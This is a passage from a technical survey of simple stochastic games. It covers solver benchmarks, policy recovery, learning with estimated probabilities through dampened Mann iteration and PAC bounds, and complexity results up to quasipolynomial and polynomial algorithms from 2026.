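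Apart from the variant based on simulation, the versions of value iteration and strategy iteration each solved between 26 and 31 games. Condon's original quadratic program solved 3, and the best of the improved programs solved 25. The table gives times in seconds for some of the games. A dash means the method did not finish. In the fifth column, the program divides the game into parts that play cannot re-enter after leaving, and solves the last parts first.

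| Game | States | Value iteration with deflating | Strategy iteration | Strategy iteration by parts | Quadratic programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of 15 × 15, first property | 480,464 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Grid of 15 × 15, second property | 480,464 | – | 825 | – | – |
| One large set where play can circle | 20,003 | 226 | – | – | – |
| 1,000 such sets of three states | 3,002 | 151 | – | 3 | 7 |
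| Markov chain with slow loops | 61 | – | – | – | under 1 |

The structure of a game mattered much more than its size. All the methods in the table solved one game with 480,464 states in seconds, but most failed on a chain with 61 states. Strategy iteration's result on that chain reflects the software more than the method, because *PRISM-games* used value iteration to solve the chains that arise during strategy iteration. Quadratic programming was also close to its limit, and rounding errors led to a wrong answer when the researchers made the chain slightly longer.

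Deflating usually added little time, especially when the program did it only once every 100 rounds. Value iteration that stopped once the values changed little between rounds gave results that were off by more than 0.1 on three games. The simulation variant, which had done well on the cloud model in 2018, was much slower than the others on many games. The researchers suggest that its older software may be part of the reason.

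Solving a game one part at a time can fail because small errors build up. In an example from the 2022 paper by Azeem and colleagues, play moves through a chain of states and repeats each one with probability ½. A program solves each state to within one in a million and uses the result to solve the state before it. By the twentieth state, the inherited error is so large that the bounds can't get close enough for the program to stop.

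Their remedy is to guess policies instead of values. After approximately solving one part of the game, the program reads off a policy for each player, solves the resulting Markov chain exactly, and checks that neither player has a better action. The guess was right in more than 99% of their test games, even when the approximation came from stopping once the values changed only slightly. The check alone can accept a wrong pair of policies, so the policies must come from good estimates. For example, the check accepts "pass" and "toss" in the two-state game, because they give the values (2, 2) and neither player has a better action at those values.

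Only 12 realistic models were available for these tests, so Azeem and colleagues also generated random ones. No method was best overall. On large games, guessing policies often took at most half as long as strategy iteration, and in some cases a tenth as long. Among the approximate methods, an earlier version of the widest-path method had the lowest total time. Random games with 10,000 states were very hard for every method, while some realistic ones with more than 100,000 were quick to solve. In 2025 tests by Phalakarn and colleagues, the newer version of the widest-path method did particularly well on games with many sets of states where play can circle.

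### From values to policies

Once the values are known, the players can use them to find optimal policies. Min can take any greedy action, but Max needs a greedy action that makes progress, which can be found using the ranking of states from the proof of the theorem. A program can compute this ranking by looking at each possible move only a limited number of times. Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen note that, for games in Condon's form, one can find optimal policies for both players in linear time given the values.

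If randomising is acceptable, Max can choose at random among all greedy actions. In the two-state game, Max then tosses a coin to choose between "stop" and "pass" on every visit to $a$. If Min keeps handing the token back, Max eventually stops and collects the point.

Choosing a policy from approximate values is riskier. If a program overestimates the value at $b$ by one millionth, "pass" looks better than "stop", and Max can end up with nothing by always passing. Solving Min's problem against the chosen policy reveals such a mistake.

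Conversely, given optimal policies, one can compute the values by solving a Markov chain. Gurvich and Miltersen point out that computing values and finding optimal policies are therefore equally hard for these games, up to polynomial factors.

Finding optimal policies from the values is much harder in mean-payoff games, which have no random moves and are scored by the long-run average payment. Dorfman and Zwick (2026) proved in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* that this task is as hard as solving the game without being given the values, again up to polynomial factors. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for either task.

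The values are little help in choosing moves, because a single payment does not affect a long-run average. The value of a position is the best value among the positions its owner can move to. If all positions have value 0, every move looks equally good, including moves into loops that lose on average.

Dorfman and Zwick build their proof on games of this kind. From any mean-payoff game, they construct a second game in which every position has the highest value in the original, without needing to know that value. They can also negate all the values in a game, and combine two games into one whose value is the average of theirs. Combining the second game with its negation gives value 0 everywhere, so the list of values contains no information. A fast method for finding policies from values would still have to solve this game, and a polynomial number of calls to that method is enough to solve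 the original.

The problem is just as hard when one player's optimal policy is known. A program can quickly find the other player's best response to that policy, but, as in simple stochastic games, that response need not be optimal. The problem becomes easy given a second number for each position, called its bias or potential, which accounts for the individual payments that the long-run average ignores.

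## When the probabilities are only estimated

The methods described so far need the exact probabilities of every move. A program that learns by trial and error has to estimate them by counting how often each action leads to each result. If 11 of Min's 20 tosses in the two-state game return the token to $a$, the program estimates the chance of a return as 0.55 instead of ½. Model-based reinforcement learning works like this, and it usually updates the values while it is still collecting samples.

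One would expect good estimates to give nearly correct values. In some games they don't, however good the estimates are.

### How a tiny error turns 0 into 1

Suppose a state has a single action, which earns nothing and returns the token to the same state with probability 1. Max never wins from there, so the value is 0. Now suppose an estimate gives Max a chance of $1/n$ of winning on each return. The estimated value $x$ satisfies

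$$x=\tfrac1n+\big(1-\tfrac1n\big)x,$$

and the only solution is $x=1$. The answer is 1 for $n=10$ and for $n$ equal to a billion, because play has unlimited time in which to hit even the smallest chance. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, gives a Markov chain with the same jump. Baldan, Gurke and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions*, add a case in which each return seems to pay $1/n$ of a point. The estimated total is then infinite, although the true total is 0.

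In *Computing Fixpoints of Learned Functions*, Baldan and colleagues rule out such errors. They require the estimated probabilities and rewards to approach the true ones, and they forbid the estimates to invent anything:

- If a transition has probability 0, its estimate is always 0.
- If an action has reward 0, its estimated reward is always 0.
- If an action cannot end play, no estimate gives it a chance of ending play.

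Plain counting meets these conditions, because an impossible event always has a count of zero. Adding one to every count, a common way to avoid zeros, violates them.

The conditions allow the opposite mistake of missing a possible transition because it has not been observed yet. If the program keeps trying every action, this mistake disappears with probability 1.

### From chains to games

Under these conditions, the values of the estimated games converge to the true values. The proof starts with Markov chains. After finitely many samples, the estimates correctly show which moves are possible, which states can end play and which rewards are positive, so the states with value 0 or infinity are the same in the estimated chain as in the true one. The other values are the only solution to a system of linear equations, and this solution changes continuously with the coefficients.

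The memoryless theorem extends the result to games. Because both players have optimal policies, the value is

$$\mathrm{val}(s)=\min_{\tau}\max_{\sigma}u_s(\sigma,\tau),$$

where $\sigma$ and $\tau$ range over finitely many policies. Each pair of policies gives a Markov chain, so each number $u_s(\sigma,\tau)$ converges. The minimum and maximum of finitely many converging numbers converge too.

In the two-state game, let $q$ be the estimated chance that "toss" returns the token. The pair pass/toss is worth $1/(1-q)$ from either state, and stop/toss is worth $1+q$ from $b$. As $q$ approaches ½, these values approach 2 and 1.5, their entries in the table of policy pairs. The game's value is 1 for every $q$, because Min never needs to toss.

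With infinitely many strategies, the last step could fail. Suppose strategy number $k$ earned 1 in the $n$-th estimated game if $k>n$, and 0 otherwise. Each strategy would earn 0 in the limit, but the best payoff in every estimated game would be 1.

The same reasoning applies to policies. If a policy is not optimal in the true game, it guarantees less than the value from some state. The estimates of its guarantee and of the value both converge to the true numbers, so the estimated guarantee eventually stays below the estimated value. After enough sampling, every policy that is optimal in the estimated game is therefore optimal in the true game, but this argument doesn't show how much sampling is enough.

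Chatterjee puts numbers on the error for parity games, which include games with a target. Take two games with $N$ states and the same possible transitions. If no probability differs by more than $d$, and $\eta$ is the smallest positive probability in the first game, their values differ by at most

$$\Big(1+\frac{d}{\eta}\Big)^{2N}-1.$$

With ten states, $\eta=0.1$ and $d=0.0001$, this bound is about 0.02. By a related bound for the same number of states and the same $\eta$, an error of up to about 0.00012 leaves every policy that is optimal in the estimated game within 0.1 of optimal in the true one. Estimating a fair coin's probability of heads that precisely typically takes about 17 million tosses. Many games need far fewer samples than this worst case, but Chatterjee describes chains in which a small error grows in proportion to the number of states.

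Less is known when the players move simultaneously and care about their long-run average payoff. Solan proved in 2003 that the estimated game's value still converges to the true value as the estimates improve, provided they give zero probability to transitions that are impossible in the true game. Neyman (2026) asks in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* whether each player has one strategy that is nearly optimal for all sufficiently good estimates, and leaves the question open.

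### Why old overestimates survive

A program can apply the Bellman operator once, collect more samples, and continue from the current numbers with the improved operator. Solving each new estimated game from scratch would also work, since the values converge, but it takes more computation because it discards the work already done.

Plain value iteration can get stuck at numbers that are too high when the probabilities are estimated. Suppose "stop" in the two-state game gives 2 points or 0 with equal probability, so its average reward is still 1, and the program knows everything except these odds. If three of the first four tries give 2 points, the estimated reward is 1.5 and the numbers at $a$ and $b$ rise to (1.5, 1.5). Later samples bring the estimate back towards 1, but (1.5, 1.5) is also a fixpoint of the true Bellman operator, so the iteration never lowers the numbers.

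### Dampened Mann iteration

The remedy of Baldan and colleagues is to shrink all the numbers slightly in every round, by less and less as time goes on. Let $f_n$ be the Bellman operator of the $n$-th estimated game and $x_n$ the current numbers. The next numbers are

$$x_{n+1}=(1-\beta_n)\big(x_n+\alpha_n\,(f_n(x_n)-x_n)\big).$$

The difference $f_n(x_n)-x_n$ is the change that ordinary value iteration would make. The learning rate $\alpha_n$ sets the fraction of this change to accept, from none at 0 to all at 1. Updating $x_n$ this way is Mann iteration, a classical method. The dampening factor $1-\beta_n$ then pulls the result towards 0.

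The dampening $\beta_n$ must tend to 0. Suppose the true value of a state is 1, the operator always returns 1, and the iterates start at or below 1. The iterates then stay at or below $1-\beta_n$, so they cannot approach 1 unless $\beta_n$ tends to 0.

The dampening must not fade too fast either, so the sum of all the $\beta_n$ must be infinite. In a loop without rewards, only dampening lowers an overestimate. If $\beta_n=1/n$ from $n=2$ on, the factors $1-\beta_n$ are ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on, and their product tends to 0, whereas with $\beta_n=1/n^2$ the product tends to ½, so half of the overestimate remains.

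Finally, $\beta_n/\alpha_n$ must tend to 0, so that the updates outweigh the dampening. If both were $1/n$, a state with true value 1 would settle at ½, where the updates and the dampening cancel. Valid choices include $\beta_n=1/n$ with either a constant learning rate or $\alpha_n=1/\sqrt n$.

Suppose the two-state game is stuck at (1.5, 1.5) in round 10 and the estimates are now exact, with $\alpha_n=1$ and $\beta_n=1/n$. The number at $a$ falls to 1.35, 1.23, 1.13, 1.04 and 0.96 over the next five rounds. From then on "stop" supports it, and the numbers climb towards (1, 1). After round 1,000 they are (0.999, 0.998). Ordinary value iteration with exact odds would have needed two rounds from (0, 0), so the protection against old errors slows convergence somewhat.

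The version from 2025 required the learning rate to settle at a positive number. It worked directly for one-player problems learned by sampling, but for games it needed enough extra samples between rounds to keep the sum of all the estimates' errors finite. Baldan and colleagues removed both restrictions in 2026. Their proof for games fixes an optimal policy for Min and deletes Min's other actions, which leaves a one-player problem. This can only raise the Bellman operator, so the numbers for the game stay at or below those for the one-player problem. They then make that problem slightly optimistic by also letting Max shift a little probability towards any next state that is already possible. The optimistic problem's operator lies above those of all later estimates, and its values approach the true ones as the permitted shift shrinks. A separate argument shows that the iteration cannot end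 up below the true values.

With a learning rate that tends to 0, the numbers can approach the true value even when the estimates include some invented transitions. For example, the state from the start of this section has a false chance of $1/n$. If $\beta_n=1/n$ and $\alpha_n=1$, the numbers approach ½, although the true value is 0. If $\alpha_n=1/\sqrt n$ instead, they approach 0. The estimates are equally wrong in both cases, but the smaller learning rates reduce the effect of each estimate, and the errors multiplied by the learning rates have a finite sum.

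### Dampening every state

In a large game, it may be better to update one state at a time, for example the states the program visits most often. Each state then needs its own learning rate and dampening. A small example from Baldan and colleagues shows that it is not enough for each state to meet the conditions separately.

Max owns two states and can move from either one to either one, always for no reward. Both values are 0, and the Bellman operator replaces both numbers by the larger of the two. Start at (1, 1) with a learning rate of 1. In even rounds, dampen the first state by $1/(n+2)$ and the second by only $1/(n+2)^2$. In odd rounds, swap the two. For each state the dampening adds up to infinity. But in every round one of the states keeps nearly all of its overestimate, and in the next round the operator copies that number to both. The larger number never falls below

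$$\prod_{k=2}^{\infty}\Big(1-\frac1{k^2}\Big)=\frac12.$$

The repaired condition divides time into blocks in which every state is updated at least once. Each block contributes the smallest dampening among the states' last updates in that block, and the sum of these minima over all blocks must be infinite. In the example, the minimum is always of order $1/n^2$, so the sum is finite.

If a program picks the next state to update at random and keeps a separate decreasing sequence, such as $1/n$, for each state, the condition holds with probability 1. In a game with 30 states, it then takes about 120 updates on average to update every state at least once.

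### Tests on random games

Baldan and colleagues tried the method on 50 random games, each with 15 states per player and at most five actions per state. They scaled the rewards so that the largest value was 1. They used only games in which ordinary value iteration with the exact probabilities converged within 10,000 iterations, which leaves out the games where it converges most slowly.

All six schemes had $\beta_n=1/n$ and differed in the learning rate: $1-1/n$, a constant 0.5, a constant 0.01, $1/n^{0.5}$, $1/n^{0.01}$, and a new random number between 0 and 1 in every round. Learning rates that shrank toward zero or varied randomly did about as well as those that settled at a positive value. Schemes whose learning rate stayed high longer reduced the error faster. This is unsurprising, because the sampling was faultless and a low learning rate mainly protects against irregular estimates.

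The researchers then compared full rounds with single updates. A full round used 30 new samples and updated all 30 states, whereas a single update used one new sample and changed one randomly chosen state. In these games, the two methods had almost the same error after the same number of samples and updates, and single updates also gave usable numbers between full rounds. Choosing the states more cleverly might work better, but the researchers did not test this.

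The convergence theorem gives no rate for sampled games, so it doesn't show how far a program's current estimates are from the game's values. It also doesn't cover model-free methods such as Q-learning, which update from the latest outcome alone and never estimate the probabilities. Their update rule changes with every sample and is right only on average. Baldan and colleagues list this case as future work.

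### Guarantees after a limited number of samples

Other researchers ask for strategies that are probably approximately correct (PAC). The user chooses an error $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $p$. The program takes a number of samples fixed in advance and must then, with probability at least $1-p$, return strategies within $\varepsilon$ of optimal.

Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026) recall in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* that, for games with a target and no deadline, this is impossible without further knowledge, even with one player. Suppose Max can either gamble for a ½ chance of winning or keep trying something that succeeds with an unknown probability $r$ each time. If $r$ is positive, Max should keep trying until it works, and wins with probability 1. If $r$ is 0, trying never works, so Max should gamble. For any fixed number of samples,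 $r$ may be so small that the program will probably see no success and cannot tell the two cases apart.

Discounting removes the difficulty, because rewards in the distant future hardly count. *Minimax Sample Complexity for Turn-based Stochastic Game* (2020) and *Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-Player Games with Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexity* (2019) study discounted games in which the program can sample any action at any state. The 2020 paper analyses the simplest approach, which is to sample every action equally often and solve the estimated game.

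Without discounting, it helps to know a lower bound on the smallest positive transition probability. If that bound is 0.05, then 200 tries of an action miss a given possible result with a probability of only about 0.000035. A program can therefore conclude with high confidence that a loop has no hidden exit. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, gave the first PAC algorithm for stochastic games with a target, which relies on knowing such a bound. It turns the counts into confidence intervals and keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value, deflating the upper bounds where play can circle. The user can stop it at any time and read the current bounds. It often gave reasonably precise results within minutes, whereas an earlier method for one player would have needed to simulate for longer than the age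 of the universe before its first update, even on some chains with 12 states. Ashok and colleagues do not say in advance how many samples a given precision will take.

Asadi and colleagues give a guarantee if the program knows a bound $L$ on how long Max needs to reach the target. Whatever strategy Min uses, Max must have a best response that reaches the target in at most about $L$ moves on average, counting only plays that reach it. A deadline of $2(L+1)/\varepsilon$ moves then changes the value by at most $\varepsilon/2$, and the players can learn the game with the deadline by working backwards from the last move. The strategies they learn depend on the number of moves played, so the players give up memoryless policies to get this guarantee.

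The bound has to allow for Min stalling. In one example, Min can either let Max win with probability 0.8 or choose an action that gives Max a 0.001 chance of winning and otherwise repeats the state. Without a deadline, Min is certain to lose if it stalls forever. With 100 moves left, stalling limits Max's chance of winning to about 0.095. Here $L$ is 1,001, even though Max can finish the game in one move from the start.

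For $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the number of samples grows in proportion to $|S|^3|A|L^7/\varepsilon^{10}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. This growth is polynomial, but the expression is already $2\times10^{20}$ with ten states, two actions, $L=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

The players can learn separately, each running their own algorithm and seeing only the states they own, but they have to cooperate while they learn. If Min always chose an action that led straight to the target, Max would win every practice game and learn nothing about the other states.

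## How hard the games are to solve

In 1992 Condon asked whether a computer can solve these games in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the length of the game's description. The question stayed open for 34 years. The first algorithms to come close appeared in October 2026, from OpenAI and in Soleymani and Farina's *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026). A polynomial-time algorithm had appeared by the end of November.

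The memoryless theorem had long given a reason to hope for such an algorithm, because it makes the answers easy to check.

### Policies as certificates

The problem is to decide whether $\mathrm{val}(s)\ge q$, given a state $s$, a fraction $q$ and a game whose rewards and probabilities are fractions. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one.

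If the answer is yes, an optimal policy for Max is a certificate. To check it, we fix the policy, solve the resulting Markov decision process for Min by linear programming, which takes polynomial time, and compare the result with $q$. If the answer is no, an optimal policy for Min is a certificate in the same way. In the two-state game, "stop" proves that $a$ is worth at least 1, and "back" proves that it is not worth 1.5.

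Without the theorem, the certificate might have no finite description, because an optimal strategy could depend on the whole history.

The problem therefore lies in both NP and coNP. If it were NP-complete, meaning that every problem in NP could be translated into it, the two classes would coincide. Every network that cannot be coloured with three colours would then have a short proof of that fact, which most researchers doubt. Few natural problems in both classes have gone long without a known polynomial algorithm. In October 2026 Dorfman and Zwick still described mean-payoff games as "one of the simplest combinatorial problems with such a status".

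### Unique certificates

A game can have several optimal policies. If "toss" gives half a point in the two-state game, both of Min's policies limit Max to 1, and either serves as a certificate. The class UP is stricter than NP because it requires every "yes" to have exactly one certificate that the checker accepts, and coUP requires the same for every "no".

The values can serve as the unique certificate if the Bellman equation has only one solution. The checker applies the Bellman operator once, confirms that no value changes, and compares the value at $s$ with the threshold. The same certificate works whether the answer is yes or no. This check fails in the original two-state game, where it would also accept the incorrect values (1.5, 1.5).

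A discount removes the false solutions but lowers the true values. If the game has a 0.1 chance of ending on every move, $b$ is worth 0.9, so a checker that required at least 1 would give the wrong answer. But if every value below $q$ is below it by at least a known gap $g$, we can choose a discount small enough that no value falls by as much as $g/2$, and compare the discounted value with $q-g/2$. If the checker accepts only fractions in lowest terms, exactly one certificate passes. The games are therefore in both UP and coUP, as long as such a gap exists and has a short description. Jurdziński proved the corresponding result for mean-payoff games in 1998.

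### How close an estimate has to be

The gap exists because the values are fractions with limited denominators. Take a game in Condon's form with $r$ coin vertices and fix optimal policies for both players. From each coin, play then runs without further choices to the next coin, to a sink, or into an endless loop. Coins from which the token cannot reach the 1-sink have value 0, so we set them aside. For each remaining coin, twice its value is the sum of the values at its two exits. Together these equations read

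$$(2I-A)\,v=b,$$

where $A$ and $b$ contain only whole numbers. By Cramer's rule, every value is a whole number divided by $\det(2I-A)$.

This determinant is at most $2^r$. Write $Q=A/2$ for the matrix of probabilities of moving from one remaining coin to another. Since the token eventually leaves these coins, the powers of $Q$ shrink to 0, and

$$\ln\det(I-Q)\;=\;-\sum_{k\ge1}\frac{\operatorname{tr}(Q^k)}{k}\;\le\;0,$$

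where the trace tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The inequality holds because $Q$ has no negative entries. So $\det(I-Q)\le1$, and doubling up to $r$ rows multiplies the determinant by at most $2^r$. No smaller bound is possible, because Max wins with probability $2^{-r}$ if $r$ coins in a row must all land heads.

Condon's bound of $4^n$ for $n$ vertices is looser but serves the same purpose. *A Generic Strategy Improvement Method for Simple Stochastic Games* (Auger, Badin de Montjoye and Strozecki, 2021) proves a tight bound on the denominators and uses it to analyse strategy improvement algorithms. Its method also works on games that may never end, so they don't have to be turned into stopping games, which would enlarge the graph.

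Two different fractions with denominators of at most $2^r$ differ by at least $4^{-r}$, so a program can round an estimate to the exact value once the error is below half of that. With five coins, the denominators are at most 32 and the error must be below 1/2048. If a program computes 0.3335, the value must be 1/3, because the nearest other candidates, 10/31 and 11/32, are too far away. For larger games, continued fractions find the right candidate quickly.

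Solving a game exactly therefore requires computing only about $2r$ binary digits of each value. These digits are easy to write down, but value iteration may need exponentially many rounds to find them.

### Reductions among games

A reduction translates one problem into another in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for the second problem also solves the first. Parity games without dice reduce to mean-payoff games. Suppose the parity game has $n$ vertices, each labeled with a number from 1 to $d$. In the mean-payoff game, Max receives $n^{d-p}$ on each visit to a vertex labeled $p$ if $p$ is even, and loses the same amount if $p$ is odd.

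Once both players have fixed their policies, play ends up in a loop of at most $n$ vertices, and the lowest number on the loop decides the winner. All vertices with that number have payments of the same sign. The loop has at most $n-1$ other vertices, and each of their payments is smaller in size by a factor of at least $n$, so together they cannot outweigh even one payment at the lowest number. Max therefore wins exactly when the average payment is positive. For example, if three vertices are numbered 1, 2 and 3, their payments are −9, 3 and −1. The payments on a loop through all three add up to −7, so Max loses, while those on a loop through 2 and 3 add up to 2, so Max wins.

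Adding a discount factor close to 1 turns the mean-payoff game into a discounted game, and Zwick and Paterson's translation turns the discounted game into a simple stochastic game. An algorithm for simple stochastic games can therefore solve all of these games.

For games with chance moves, the reductions run in both directions. Soleymani and Farina cite a 2009 theorem of Andersson and Miltersen that turn-based stochastic games with parity, long-run average, discounted or terminal payoffs are all as hard as simple stochastic games, up to polynomial factors, if the discount factor is part of the input. These reductions may require solving several games of one kind to answer a question about a game of another kind. The known route from stochastic parity games to simple stochastic games went through several intermediate models until Berthon and colleagues found a direct translation in 2025.

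The games also reduce to semidefinite feasibility, a problem in optimisation. Given a symmetric matrix $M$ whose entries depend linearly on some unknowns, the problem is to decide whether the unknowns can be chosen to make $M$ positive semidefinite, meaning that $x^{\mathsf T}Mx\ge0$ for every vector $x$. *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility* translates constraints built from maxima, sums and averages into this form.

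Averages fit because the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}X&Z\\Z&Y\end{pmatrix}$$

is positive semidefinite exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are non-negative and $Z^2\le XY$. If we write $X=B^x$, $Y=B^y$ and $Z=B^z$ for some large base $B$, the last condition becomes $z\le(x+y)/2$. Maxima come from sums. The constraint $Z\le X+Y$ allows $z$ to exceed the larger of $x$ and $y$ by at most $\log_B2$, which is tiny when $B$ is large.

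Until the games could be solved in polynomial time, this reduction was a reason to think that semidefinite feasibility is hard.

### Faster than trying every policy

If Max owns $n$ states with two actions each, exhaustive search solves up to $2^n$ decision processes for Min. In 1995 Ludwig found a randomised algorithm that needs only $e^{O(\sqrt n)}$ steps on average. (The notation $O(\cdot)$ hides constant factors.) In its general form, Random-Action-Removal, it works as follows:

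1. Start with any policy for Max.
2. Pick at random an action that the policy does not use. Delete it and solve the smaller game by the same method, starting from the current policy.
3. Restore the deleted action. If switching to it does not improve the policy, stop. Otherwise make the switch and return to step 2 with the full game.

To see why randomness helps, suppose each of Max's states has two actions. For each state, consider the best policy that keeps the current action there, and suppose for simplicity that we can rank these $n$ policies from worst to best. Step 2 finds one of them at random. If it finds the $i$-th worst and the restored action improves on it, the new policy beats all $i$ policies up to that rank. Since Max's policy only improves from then on, it can never return to the old actions at those $i$ states. Only $n-i$ states still leave Max a choice. The expected number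 of switches $T(n)$ therefore satisfies

$$T(n)\;\le\;T(n-1)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+T(n-i)\big),\qquad T(0)=0.$$

For 20 states this gives at most about 709 switches, although Max has 1,048,576 policies. Gärtner showed that the number of switches for $n$ states is at most $e^{2\sqrt n}$.

*Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm*, which Uri Zwick published in July 2026, covers states with more than two actions. If Max has $m$ actions in total, the new bound on the expected number of switches is $e^{O(\sqrt{n\ln(m/n)})}$, while the older bound had $m/\sqrt n$ in place of $m/n$. The older analysis treated the actions as one large pool, as in linear programming. Zwick's analysis uses the fact that each action belongs to a particular state, so ruling out actions can leave a state with only one action. With 100 states and three actions at each, the expected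 number of switches is at most $e^{2\sqrt{200}}$, or about $2\times10^{12}$, while Max has about $5\times10^{47}$ policies. A more complicated algorithm achieved the same kind of bound in 2015.

Other methods are fast when the game has few random vertices. Play between two coin tosses involves no luck. If the players know how the random vertices rank by value, each can steer towards the best one they can force, and a graph search finds the moves. Gimbert and Horn (2008), in *Simple Stochastic Games with Few Random Vertices are Easy to Solve*, try every ranking of the $k$ random vertices. This takes time

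$$O\big(k!\,(|V||E|+|p|)\big)$$

for $|V|$ vertices, $|E|$ edges and probabilities of at most $|p|$ bits. Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen lowered the bound to $O(k2^k(k\log k+n))$ for fair coins and $n$ vertices. With 20 coins, $k!$ is about $2.4\times10^{18}$ and $k2^k$ is about 21 million. Auger, Coucheney and Strozecki allow arbitrary probabilities and search the rankings by a randomised form of bisection, with an expected time polynomial in $2^k$ and $|p|$.

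Discounted games are easy if the discount factor $\lambda$ is fixed in advance. Ye proved that Howard's rule solves one-player problems with $n$ states and $m$ actions in at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{mn}{1-\lambda}\log\frac{n}{1-\lambda}\right)$$

rounds. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, improved this bound and extended the result to two players. "Strongly polynomial" means that the number of arithmetic operations does not depend on how many digits the rewards and probabilities have. But the bound is of no use for undiscounted games. The discount that Gurvich and Miltersen need for ten states and $M=10$ has $1-\lambda$ of about $10^{-220}$, so the bound exceeds $10^{220}$ rounds.

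Hard cases may be rare, which would help explain why strategy iteration does well in practice. For mean-payoff and discounted games without chance moves, Loff and Skomra and, independently, Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo found algorithms that run in polynomial time on average when small random noise is added to the payments.

### Quasipolynomial time

A discounted game has a contraction as its Bellman operator, and its values are the fixpoint. Soleymani and Farina solve this more general problem. Their algorithm takes any map $f$ from the $d$-dimensional unit cube to itself that satisfies

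$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|\;\le\;(1-\gamma)\,\|x-y\|,$$

where $\|x-y\|$ is the largest difference in any coordinate. For a game, $d$ is the number of states and $\gamma$ is the chance of ending that the discount adds to every move.

Applying $f$ once moves at least one coordinate of $x$ toward the fixpoint $x^*$. If $i$ is a coordinate in which $x$ is farthest from $x^*$, then $f_i(x)$ is closer to $x_i^*$ than $x_i$ was. Other coordinates may move away from it. In the two-state game with a chance of 0.1 of ending on every move, the fixpoint is (1, 0.9), and $f$ sends (1.3, 1) to (1, 1.17). The number at $a$, which was farther off, falls to its fixpoint value, but the number at $b$ rises, although it was already too high. Because the algorithm is not given $x^*$, it cannot determine which of the two numbers moved in the right direction.

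The algorithm keeps a cube that is certain to contain $x^*$ and shortens every side by an eighth in each round. For each coordinate, it must choose whether to cut the slice from the lower or the upper end. If $x_i^*$ lies in the lowest eighth, only the upper slice is safe to remove, and if it lies in the highest eighth, only the lower slice is. In between, either slice is safe to remove. The algorithm therefore needs a label for each face of the cube that is correct whenever $x^*$ is very near to or very far from that face. After 104 rounds, the sides are shorter than one millionth, however small $\gamma$ is.

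Finding the labels takes the most computation. Later steps shift the faces separately, so the box's sides may differ in length. Let $t$ be half the median side length. The algorithm fixes the coordinates with longer and median sides at their midpoints and solves for the coordinates with shorter sides. It then fixes the coordinates with shorter and median sides at their midpoints and solves for those with longer sides. Both problems are contractions in at most $d/2$ coordinates, so the algorithm can solve each one recursively. It then moves some coordinates into a range that depends on $t$, combines the two solutions into a point $x$, and computes $f(x)$.

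If $f(x)$ is almost equal to $x$, the search is over. Otherwise, let $\delta=\|x-x^*\|$. The construction ensures that the nearest face is at most $t-\delta$ from $x^*$ and the farthest at least $t+\delta$. The algorithm measures from $f(x)$ because it cannot measure from $x^*$. This changes each distance by at most $(1-\gamma)\delta$, which is less than $\delta$. The nearest face is therefore still less than $t$ from $f(x)$ and the farthest more than $t$, so the algorithm labels both correctly.

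The labels are certain only for faces whose distances are within a margin proportional to $\gamma$ of the smallest or largest distance. Shrinking the cube requires a margin of an eighth of its side. Repeatedly shifting the faces by the smaller margin would eventually cover the larger one, but would take a number of steps proportional to $1/\gamma$ or worse.

Boosting, a machine-learning technique that combines many unreliable votes into a reliable majority, gets there much faster. It tallies the votes for each face and gives more weight in the next round to faces whose votes have mostly been wrong. If every new vote is right on at least three quarters of the total weight, each vote shrinks the total to at most $\sqrt3/2$, or about 87%, of its previous size. With 20 faces, the total starts at 20 and is below 1 after 21 votes, at which point the majority is right for every face.

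Ordinary boosting uses examples whose correct labels are known, but here the algorithm has to find those labels. Soleymani and Farina therefore track only an upper bound on the weight. The algorithm moves the faces in small steps and checks which labels change. This either determines the labels directly or shows that most of the weight belongs to faces close to the extreme. In the second case, the algorithm calls the same procedure once with half the margin, which correctly labels enough of the weight for the majority vote to make progress.

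Each level of the recursion on coordinates multiplies the work by roughly $\log(1/\gamma\varepsilon)$ to a power proportional to $\log d$. Halving $d$ until one coordinate is left takes about $\log d$ levels, so the total for an error of $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$\left(\log\frac1{\gamma\varepsilon}\right)^{C\log^2 d}$$

operations and evaluations of $f$, for some constant $C$. If $f$ merely never increases distances, applying the method to $(1-\varepsilon/2)f$ gives a point that $f$ moves by at most $\varepsilon$, in time $\log(1/\varepsilon)^{O(\log^2 d)}$.

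This is fast enough for undiscounted games because the bound depends on $\gamma$ only through its logarithm. When $\gamma$ is $10^{-220}$, value iteration may need about $7\times10^{219}$ rounds to halve the error, but $\log_2(1/\gamma)$ is only about 731. In general, the discount and the precision needed for an exact answer have polynomially many digits, so the base of the bound is a power of $d$ and the whole bound is $2^{O(\log^3 d)}$. This is quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of $d$ but far more slowly than $2^{\sqrt d}$. The advantage appears only in very large games. Even with all hidden constants set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, $2^{\log^3 n}$ drops below $e^{2\sqrt n}$ only at around 30 million states.

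At about the same time, an internal OpenAI model produced a family of quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). One of the collection's papers, dated October 5, gives an algorithm that finds all vertices of non-negative value in a turn-based stochastic mean-payoff game. Subtracting $q$ from every payment makes the algorithm find the vertices of value at least $q$ instead, so a program can narrow down the values by binary search. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives the algorithm's running time as $2^{O((\log(L+2))^2)}$, where $L$ is the length of the input. The exponent is smaller than Soleymani and Farina's.

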